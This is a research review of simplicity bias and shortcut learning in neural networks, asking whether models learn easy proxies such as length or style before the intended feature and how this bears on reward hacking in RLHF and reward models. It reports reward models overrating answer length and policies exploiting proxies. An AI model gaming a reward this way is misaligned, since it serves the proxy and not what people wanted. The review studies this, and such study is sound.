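Before the network learned the proxy, the average was 1/2, so the gradient for the target is now $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its original size. This factor is 0.96 for a proxy that is right 60% of the time, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%, and it reaches zero only if the proxy is perfect.

The calculation also applies to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with the difference between two answers' scores as the margin. Length is a weak proxy on WebGPT, where the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, and it would slow the learning of a perfect target by only about 1%. This estimate is rough because real preference labels are noisy and several proxies together may predict them much better than length does, but length alone is still very unlikely to slow learning much on that dataset.

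Qiu and colleagues tested how a proxy affects learning of the target feature, using strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. In one set of experiments, each feature was a parity, the product of certain entries in the string. A parity of more entries is harder to learn because no smaller group of those entries helps predict it. Simpler proxies delayed learning of the target more, but even a proxy almost as complex as the target delayed it noticeably. The strength of the proxy's correlation with the answer made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay grew sharply.

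But even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly. They received new examples throughout training, so they could not memorise the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. That may be why the two studies' results differed so much.

The network did not always learn one feature before the other either. With parities, it learned the proxy first and the target much later. Qiu and colleagues also tried staircase functions, in which learning the simpler terms helps with learning the more complex ones. With these, the network learned both features at the same time, although the proxy was simpler. They consider staircases more realistic because the loss curves look more like those on real data.

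Networks often kept the proxy after learning the target. When the correlation was strong, the neurons that computed the proxy hardly changed and still affected the output. At $\lambda$ of about 0.6, the proxy faded as the network learned the target.

#### Keeping the gradient alive

If starvation is the cause, preventing the network from becoming too confident should help it learn the target. Pezeshki and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on large outputs. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the group where the network did worst rose from 40% to 83%, although this required a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune.

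They also used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%. This second result is weaker evidence about simplicity because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. A digit's shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels, so colour was the more predictive feature in training as well as the simpler one.

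### Learned but underweighted features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a proxy has often learned the target too. They used Waterbirds, a set of images that paste land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In one version, the background matched the bird in every training image. A network trained on this version was right on only 38% of the worst group of test images, such as water birds on land. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network was right on 94% of the worst group. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

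The network had information about the birds but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this by retraining only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. They retrained it on a small set of examples in which the proxy did not predict the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for four standard tasks, two with images and two with text.

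| Task | Proxy feature | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 55.6% | 70.1% |

They used BERT, a pre-trained language model, for the text tasks. Its gains were smaller, and it still made many mistakes on the worst groups.

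Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the paired images from Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, their network got every image wrong in at least one of the groups where the digit and the other picture disagreed. A probe could still read the other picture accurately from the network when it showed a second digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit was right in 99% of the training images, the probe succeeded with all three kinds of picture. This fits the formula above, in which a perfect proxy leaves the target none of its gradient and a 99% proxy leaves it 4%. The extreme image results of Shah and colleagues may therefore depend on the digit matching the label in every training image.

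Probes do not always recover the unused feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bits, a probe could reliably read the hard feature only when the network used it. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but argue that networks learn the target well in many practical cases.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. So group DRO had mostly improved how the network weighted its features, not the features themselves.

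Many of these networks' bird features came from pre-training. When Izmailov and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, leaving the rest untrained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. On the other image datasets, training on the task itself improved the features more.

In fine-tuning, "learned" can mean that the model represents a feature or that its answers depend on it. A pre-trained model may already represent the target in a form a probe could read before fine-tuning starts, yet base its answers on the proxy for the whole run. A test of learning order therefore has to measure both what a probe can find in the model and what the model's answers depend on.

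### How far simplicity depends on the network

Hermann and colleagues conclude from their kernel analysis that nonlinear networks inevitably have a shortcut bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the bias toward simple functions comes from the network's design, particularly its activation function, the nonlinear step applied at each neuron. Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

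Researchers used an automatic search to design new activation functions and tested them on images that combined a digit with a photograph. Both parts predicted the label in training. A small ReLU network relied only on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With one of the new functions, the network made more use of the photograph, and with another it favoured the digit. All the networks were trained with gradient descent, so gradient descent alone can't explain why the ReLU network relied on the digit.

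This result has two limits. The search used validation images in which only one part predicted the label, so it required knowing which part to favour. With long enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple features. The features a network used early in training were a poor guide to the ones it used at the end.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the bias also depends on residual connections and layer normalisation, which are both standard in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers with random weights also produce simple sequences. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias on small logical functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from. So not all networks have the bias, but current language models probably do.

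### Is "simple" measured independently?

If "simple" only means "whatever the network learned first", then networks learn simple features first by definition, and the claim can't be used to predict anything. Some of the literature comes close to this definition. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticises earlier measures for relying on carefully controlled datasets and on the trained model's performance, such as the difference in accuracy between proxy and target features.

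The main experiments avoid the problem because the researchers ranked the features before testing which one the network used. Shah and colleagues counted the straight pieces in the decision boundary each feature requires, Hermann and Lampinen probed untrained networks, and Hermann and colleagues set the scale of each feature. In each case the network could have used the lower-ranked feature, which would have counted against the hypothesis.

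Simplicity bias is harder to study in natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the proxies in real data are simple. A network's reliance on a proxy does not confirm that the proxy is simple, since the network may have used it because it was more predictive or more common.

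A stronger test is to measure each feature on its own and then predict the result of the contest. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, did this with handwritten digits that also had a colour and a small watermark. They shuffled everything except one feature, trained networks on more and more examples, and recorded the extra loss that built up before the network had learned the feature. This gives a learning cost $C$ in bits. They also measured the loss per example, $\ell$, that remains once a network has learned the feature. With $N$ training examples, relying on a feature costs $C + N\ell$ in total, and they predict that the network will rely on the feature with the lowest total. It should switch from the proxy to the target at

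$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{proxy}}}{\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}.$$

For example, if the target takes 5,000 more bits to learn but saves half a bit on each example, the network should switch to it at 10,000 examples. Across all the variations of the task that Marty and colleagues tested, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. "Simple" still means "quickly learned" here, but they measured it in separate training runs, so the prediction could have failed.

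The theory also covers proxies that are more complex than the target. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digits did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of data, simplicity bias led the networks to rely on the digits, which were the target, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. Someone who looked only for simple proxies would fail to predict this kind of hack.

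Marty and colleagues predicted which feature a network relies on after training on a given amount of data, not the order in which it learns features during one run. They also started their networks from random weights, and they suggest that pre-training would make the target easier to learn, so the switch would happen with less data.

Measuring features separately is also harder in text. Researchers can shuffle the colours of digits without changing their shapes, but they can't shuffle correctness among answers without changing length or tone. The kernel measure from the previous section uses only a feature's values on the training examples, so it can't distinguish two features that always agree there. Both measurements need examples where the proxy and the target disagree, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones.

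## Does ease of extraction predict what a fine-tuned language model relies on?

Researchers can use templates to generate sentences in which grammatical correctness varies separately from length or vocabulary. They can then measure how easily a model picks up each feature, fine-tune it on sentences where correctness and the other feature usually go together, and test it on sentences where they don't.

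### Measuring extractability in bits

The accuracy of a probe trained to detect a feature can be a misleading measure of the feature's extractability, though it is the obvious one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, an early pre-trained language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising the words. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones.

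Their alternative is description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the model's representation of each text. One way to calculate it is an online code:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a probe, its starting weights and its training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a first small block of labels uncompressed. A yes-or-no label costs 1 bit.
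3. Both sides train the probe on the labels sent so far, so they end up with identical probes.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until the receiver has all the labels.

Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, sent in blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$. If the first block holds $m$ labels and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_b$, the total is

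$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

The total description length is closely related to the area under the probe's learning curve, and depends on both the probe's final performance and how much data it needs to reach it. With ELMo, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, so description length ranks them correctly, whereas accuracy did not. The total $C + N\ell$ that Marty and colleagues used for image networks is a description length of this kind.

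Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in two blocks. The first 100 cost 1 bit each, whatever the feature. After training on them, the probe for the proxy gives the right label a probability of about 93%, so the other 900 labels cost 0.1 bits each. The probe for the target manages only about 66%, and its labels cost 0.6 bits each. The totals are

$$100 + 900 \times 0.1 = 190 \quad\text{and}\quad 100 + 900 \times 0.6 = 640.$$

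The proxy's description length is 0.30 times the target's, so the proxy is easier to extract. If ease of extraction determines what a model relies on, a model fine-tuned on data where both features predict the label should rely on the proxy.

The ratio also depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 labels and the same code lengths per label, the totals would be 1,090 and 6,040 bits, giving a ratio of 0.18. So description lengths are only comparable between datasets of the same size.

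### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used description length to investigate why BERT relied on word overlap after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another. The fine-tuned model classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. Yet a probe could extract who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Word overlap was also the less predictive feature, since 10% of the training pairs with overlapping words were not labeled as implications.

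They hypothesized that two things determine which feature a model uses. The first is relative extractability, which they measure as $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, where MDL is minimum description length, $s$ is the proxy and $t$ is the target. A ratio below 1 means the proxy is easier to extract. The second is the evidence against the proxy, meaning the share of training examples that contain the proxy without the target. These counterexamples show that the proxy alone is not sufficient for the label.

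They built 20 pairs of features around three rules of English grammar. One rule concerns words like "ever", which need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The target is a correctly placed negation, and the proxy is a negation word anywhere in the sentence. Other proxies include sentence length, tense and particular opening words.

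Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained transformers (T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and trained an LSTM, an older type of network, starting from ready-made word vectors. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model solved the task almost perfectly, with an F-score above 0.99. They calculated the rank correlation between that share and the relative extractability of the target. A value of −1 would mean that the easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, without exception. They repeated the calculation with a similar measure of extractability, the area under the validation loss curve.

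| Model | Correlation using description length | Correlation using area under the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| LSTM | −0.58 | 0.02 |

The link is fairly strong for the first three models and weaker for GPT-2, which is the most similar in design to current chat models. For the LSTM, the strength of the link depends on the measure, perhaps because the LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing proxy. BERT and T5 learned every target in isolation, so an inability to learn the target doesn't explain why they sometimes relied on a proxy.

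When the target was the easier feature to extract, the models tended to use it even without counterexamples, when both features matched the label perfectly. With enough counterexamples, all four transformers learned the target in all 20 pairs. Models therefore need fewer counterexamples to learn a target that is easier to extract.

An experiment with artificial data shows that a network can need many more counterexamples to stop relying on a proxy when the target is harder to extract. Lovering and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the proxy. Counterexamples amounting to 0.1% of the data were enough when the target was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as the proxy. The network still failed with far more counterexamples when the target was that the first and last numbers match. The description length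 of this second target was about 398,000 bits, compared with 370 for the proxy. The target's figure is roughly 2 bits per label, worse than sending the labels uncompressed, because the probes overfitted the small early blocks.

#### What the correlation means

Lovering and colleagues measured a feature's description length by fine-tuning the whole model to detect it on larger and larger blocks of data, rather than training a small probe on a frozen model. This shows how much data the model needs to learn each feature separately, and that amount predicts which feature the model will use when they compete. The correlation is therefore less surprising than if it had come from the pre-trained representations alone. The measurement can still serve as a forecast, since it is made before the fine-tuning it predicts, but it requires labelled examples of the target feature and a good deal of extra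 training.

When ease was measured by the area under the loss curve, the proxy's ease alone predicted the results for RoBERTa as well as the relative measure did (−0.72 for both). The 20 pairs share three grammatical rules and a few proxies, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown the relationship to be causal. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether its choice changes. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, did something similar with toy networks. The input had a cue that gave the right label 96% of the time and a context that always determined the label. Without pre-training, the weights on the cue grew first. The network became fully accurate only after the weights on the part of the context where the cue was unreliable overtook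 the weights on the cue.

Chiang then pre-trained the first layer to predict the cue from the context, much as BERT learns to predict hidden words. This makes some of the information in the context as easy to use as the cue. With 500 possible contexts, a two-layer network took an average of 1,953 steps to become fully accurate without pre-training and 857 with it. When the cue had no connection with the label, pre-training made almost no difference (392 steps against 407). So pre-training helped by reducing the cue's influence, as we would expect if ease of extraction affects what a network relies on, though the experiment used only a very small linear network.

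### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

The evidence from natural datasets is less clear. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on reading-comprehension questions that the models could answer with any of several shortcuts. They tested the models throughout training on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked.

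For questions whose answer is a phrase from the passage, both models relied most on the shortcut of choosing an answer from the first sentence, and this was clear within the first few hundred steps. That shortcut also had the shortest description length of the three in three of four cases. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In that case, matching words between question and passage had a shorter description length (3,730 bits against 4,220), but RoBERTa still relied more on the first sentence.

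On multiple-choice questions, description length predicted which shortcut models ended up preferring, but not which they learned first. One shortcut was to pick the option containing a word that happened to be common in correct options, and the other was to pick the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. On RACE, a set of exam questions, the word shortcut had a description length of 520 bits for BERT, and the overlap shortcut had one of 4,160 bits. The models relied more on overlap early in training, but more on the word by the end.

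Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer can detect overlap from the start through its attention mechanism, but needs hundreds of steps to learn which word is common in correct options. The online code may also contribute, because it trains a fresh probe on each amount of data and so measures how many examples a feature takes to learn. The order of learning within one run depends on how many gradient steps each feature takes. If a feature needed few examples but many steps, ranking features by description length would place it too early.

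Their results on counterexamples appear to contradict those of Lovering and colleagues, because easier shortcuts took a smaller share of counterexamples to overcome. They increased the share of questions on which a shortcut failed until the model did equally well with and without the shortcut. This took 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for overlap. For the two hardest shortcuts, a performance gap remained at almost every share.

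The two studies define success differently, which may explain the conflict. Lovering and colleagues required near-perfect answers on a task where the target was always sufficient. Shinoda and colleagues required equal scores on two sets of natural questions, one of which no shortcut can solve. Those questions may be harder, so a model that ignored the shortcut might still do worse on them. Even so, their results do not support the rule that an easier proxy takes more evidence to overcome.

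The effect of evidence alone is clearer. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), a model trained mainly on questions with shortcuts did worse on harder questions without them. When more than 70% of the training questions had a shortcut, the model would answer a "when" question with any date and failed to recognise a paraphrase. With enough hard questions in training, it could answer both kinds.

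Training data can also change how easy a proxy is to extract. *ALVIN* (2024) compares ways of choosing which examples to label for fine-tuning, and measures how easily a probe can extract two common proxies, word overlap and negation, afterwards. Earlier selection methods made these proxies easier to extract, while ALVIN's method left them harder to extract than any other method compared. Extractability measured before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date midway through the run.

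### Repeating the test with reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability also matters in reinforcement learning by training GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method.

The model continued the openings of film reviews. If the prompt contained the target feature, it earned reward for positive text, and otherwise for negative text. With $x$ as the prompt, $y$ as the continuation and $M$ as the score from a separate network that rates how positive a text is, the reward was

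$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if the target is present,} \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if it is absent,} \end{cases}$$

where $x+y$ is the whole text. They rescaled this to run from 0 to 1. As in the grammar experiments, a proxy in the prompt usually accompanied the target, and they varied the share of counterexamples, prompts with the proxy but not the target. A model that relied on the proxy would write positive text for these and lose reward. The table gives the share of counterexamples in training that the model needed before it earned high reward on proxy-only prompts.

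| Target feature | Proxy feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, after the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
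| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order fits the hypothesis. The model needed no counterexamples when the target was easier to extract than the proxy, but when the target was harder to extract, it needed more of them as the ratio fell. The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles reversed, so the features alone can't explain the difference between those rows.

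Cruz and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger version of GPT-2, in a similar task about toxic text, and in a small transformer they trained to write rising or falling sequences of digits. For the larger GPT-2, they reused the description lengths from the smaller one, which assumes that the same features are easy to extract from both models.

The 0.5 in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. At that share, the target is absent from three-quarters of the training prompts, and the model's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time. That policy earns high reward on proxy-only prompts, where negative text is correct, without using the target.

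Prompts that contain only the target are a stricter test, because the model can't succeed on them just by ignoring the proxy. No such prompts appeared in training. More counterexamples led to more reward on these prompts for the rating task, but not for most of the tasks with hard targets. Counterexamples can thus stop a model from relying on the proxy without teaching it the target. The model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it had seen.

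Cruz and colleagues also discarded every run in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, because they took this failure as a sign that training had not converged. They argue that developers would discard such models too. But a developer watching for hacks also has to deal with unstable runs, and the discarded runs might have followed a different pattern.

#### How far this carries over to reward hacking

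GPT-2 and the models that Lovering and colleagues tested are small and old. Each experiment set one proxy against one target, whereas real preference data have many overlapping proxies. Both studies also report what the model relied on after training, which leaves open whether it learned the easier feature first. Shinoda and colleagues' multiple-choice results show that the feature a model learns first can differ from the one it relies on after training.

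A larger gap is that the features in Cruz and colleagues' experiments are in the prompt, so the model has to detect a hyphen and respond to it. The usual proxies in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such as length and a confident tone, are in the answer, so the policy also has to produce them. Description length measures only how easy a feature is to detect.

The reward in Cruz and colleagues' experiments was also correct, yet the model learned the wrong rule. The reward always depended on the target, so relying on the proxy lost reward whenever the two disagreed. In reward hacking, by contrast, the proxy earns reward even when the target is missing.

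The results should carry over better to reward models, because length and tone are features of the answers they read and score. Automatic markers for spoken English are a close parallel. According to *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), markers based on fine-tuned language models pick up an answer's length through attention and position encodings, even though length isn't a separate input. Developers therefore can't just remove it, as they could in older systems that took length as a number.

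### Newer and larger models

Studies of newer models mostly test which features a model relies on without measuring how easy each one is to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. GPT-3 then had to label new texts for which the two features predicted different labels. The model's weights did not change, so this tested learning from a prompt, not fine-tuning.

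When the label could depend on a review's sentiment or on its length, final punctuation mark or use of a certain word, GPT-3 generally based its predictions on sentiment. A program can count words far more easily than judge sentiment, but pre-training on human text evidently makes a model more likely to use sentiment than these simpler features.

The preference also changed with further training. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base GPT-3 model relied on word overlap in 69.5% of the cases where overlap and meaning disagreed, compared with 39.2% for an instruction-tuned version. A ranking of features measured on a base model may therefore be wrong for the instruction-tuned model that a developer fine-tunes.

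Evidence had less effect in prompts than in Lovering and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Si and colleagues replaced half of the examples in the prompt with ones that fitted only the intended feature. The instruction-tuned model's agreement with that feature rose from 59.1% to 68.5%, averaged over the tasks other than sentiment. Si and colleagues note that extractability doesn't extend straightforwardly to learning from prompts.

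Later models also use word overlap. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) gives an example where Google's Gemini-Pro matched a string of words from the first sentence and ignored the sentence's clause structure, much as BERT had done with the lawyer and the judge.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied proxies that mostly appear in the answer, as they do in RLHF. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning and two preference-learning methods, DPO and KTO. In one dataset, the good answers to questions about a document contained a date and the bad ones did not. They compared training sets with this pattern in 10% and 90% of the examples.

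Dates and particular words are among the easiest features to detect, but these proxies did almost no damage to accuracy. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the document questions was 39.9% when 10% of the examples had the date pattern and 42.3% when 90% did. With DPO, it was 31.1% and 30.2%. The worst damage came from a dataset in which the good answer was always "no answer", where accuracy with supervised fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8%.

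This counts against the simplest prediction, that a model will learn an easy and highly predictive proxy instead of the target. But Shuieh and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct, and a model could add a needless date to every answer and still be right. *UNMASK* (2026) tests reliance in text classifiers more directly, by checking whether a cue makes the model more likely to predict the associated label even when that label is wrong.

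*Belief-Sim* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned to predict how susceptible people are to misinformation relied little on shortcuts. When training updated only the output layer, removing or altering a shortcut changed almost none of the predictions. When training updated the whole model, the largest effect was in Qwen, where about 11% of predictions changed on one dataset. How much a model relies on a proxy may depend on how much fine-tuning can change the model, as well as on the proxy and the data.

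The most recent large models pick up odd proxies from their training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for such behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, and in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a prompt merely uses formal words. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also learned to respond to questions containing LaTeX, a typesetting code, by calling a mathematics program that it can't run. It still did this after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

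Murray and colleagues also tested the effect of counterexamples. About 250 training prompts taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also rejected true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It made this mistake less often when they retrained it with fewer of these prompts or added prompts with true claims. They did not measure whether the format was easier to extract than the truth of the claim. For "elucidate", counting which words appear alongside code would have revealed the risk without any measure of extractability.

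## Do reward models learn length and style before quality?

The most direct measurements of learning order in reward models come from WorldPM, whose early results on long and short answers appeared in the first section. Wang and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs. The models saw each pair only once, so they could not improve by memorising pairs.

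Accuracy stayed near its early level of 82% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. On the other pairs, it rose from 57% by about the same number of points each time the amount of data doubled.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a model that ranked answers purely by length would be right whenever the longer answer won and wrong whenever it lost. The early WorldPM models did much better than that on pairs where the longer answer lost. In a similar StackExchange dataset, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. If the share was the same here, the early models ranked about 72% of all pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. By the earliest measurement, the models had learned to use both length and something else, and the results don't show which they learned first.

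### Do the models rely on style too much?

Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the models' choices followed style, using the phi coefficient. This is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, such as whether the model prefers answer A and whether answer A is the longer one. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs in which the first variable is $i$ and the second is $j$, and a dot means adding up both values, then

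$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}.$$

When the two answers are in random order, this simplifies to $\phi = 2q - 1$, where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer. A model that always picks the longer answer has a $\phi$ of 1, and one that picks it half the time has a $\phi$ of 0. Human labels that favour the longer answer 59.6% of the time have a $\phi$ of 0.19.

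The models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the human labels did. They also correlated more strongly with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, though these correlations were weaker than those with length. Both of the models' correlations tended to fall as training data and model size increased. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on style at first and gradually corrected this.

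However, the human labels are the wrong standard for this. A judge who knew only which answer was longer, and that longer answers win 60% of the time, would do best by picking the longer one every time. The judge's $\phi$ would be 1, far above that of the labels, even though the judge had used length correctly. Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias avoids this problem by comparing a network with the best possible classifier.

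The same comparison is possible here with a simple model. Suppose a judge gives length exactly the weight it deserves and also has some noisy evidence $x$ about quality. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, the judge's log-odds that the longer answer is better are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + d\,x,$$

where $x$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $d/2$ if the longer answer is better and $-d/2$ if it is worse. The larger $d$ is, the better the judge can recognise quality. With $p = 0.596$, the judge's results are as follows.

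| Strength of quality evidence ($d$) | Accuracy when longer is better | Accuracy when shorter is better | $\phi$ between choice and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 82% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.22 |

At $d = 1.1$, the judge's accuracy almost matches that of the early WorldPM models. As its evidence improves to $d = 1.5$, its accuracy rises by only 2 points on pairs where the longer answer is better, but by 11 points on the other pairs. Its $\phi$ falls towards that of the labels but stays above it. An ideal judge would therefore produce much the same pattern as WorldPM without ever overrating length.

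This calculation assumes normally distributed evidence and takes $p$ from a different sample of StackExchange, so it can't rule out that WorldPM overrated length. But it does show that the published figures don't establish that WorldPM did. The order of learning is better supported. In every row of the table, the judge has already learned all it can about length, and only its evidence about quality improves.

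Tests with clear right and wrong answers also show gradual progress on quality. On those with inserted factual errors or well-written but off-topic answers, the loss fell as a power law of the amount of data for models of every size. A power law has no flat stretch at the start, so the models did not finish learning style before they began to learn quality. On six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, the smallest model made no progress. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved consistently.

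In another experiment, WorldPM picked the best of 256 answers that another model had written to each prompt. Its picks became shorter on average as training went on. On Alpaca Eval, a benchmark whose AI judge tends to favour long answers, the largest model's picks scored best after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, which instructs its judge to value concise answers, the scores kept improving until 10 million pairs. A developer who used Alpaca Eval to decide when to stop training would have stopped while the model still relied heavily on length.

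### Confident predictions and length balancing

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied the training of smaller reward models. They used LLaMA-7B and three datasets: human ratings from WebGPT, StackExchange answers with upvotes as labels (Stack), and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply. The table shows how often the longer answer won in each dataset and the results before and after they balanced the data by length. The correlations are between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt.

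| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Preferring the longer answer is a weak rule on all three datasets, yet the rewards followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues looked at how well the reward model learned each training pair. They trained it for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded its confidence in each pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If $r_e$ is the reward model in epoch $e$, the average confidence for pair $i$ is

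$$\bar{c}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\big[r_e(x_i, y_i^+) - r_e(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

A value near zero means the model barely distinguished the two answers, and a large negative value means it was confidently wrong. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each group.

The reward model's confidence was near zero on most pairs, so it had learned little from them. When it was confident, it usually chose the longer answer if it was right and nearly always did if it was wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learns to prefer length from a small set of easy pairs and has difficulty learning from the rest.

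Noisy labels may contribute to reward models learning length and style before quality. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues) found that noisy preferences and irrelevant input features both made learned rewards more likely to go wrong, even when test error was minimal.

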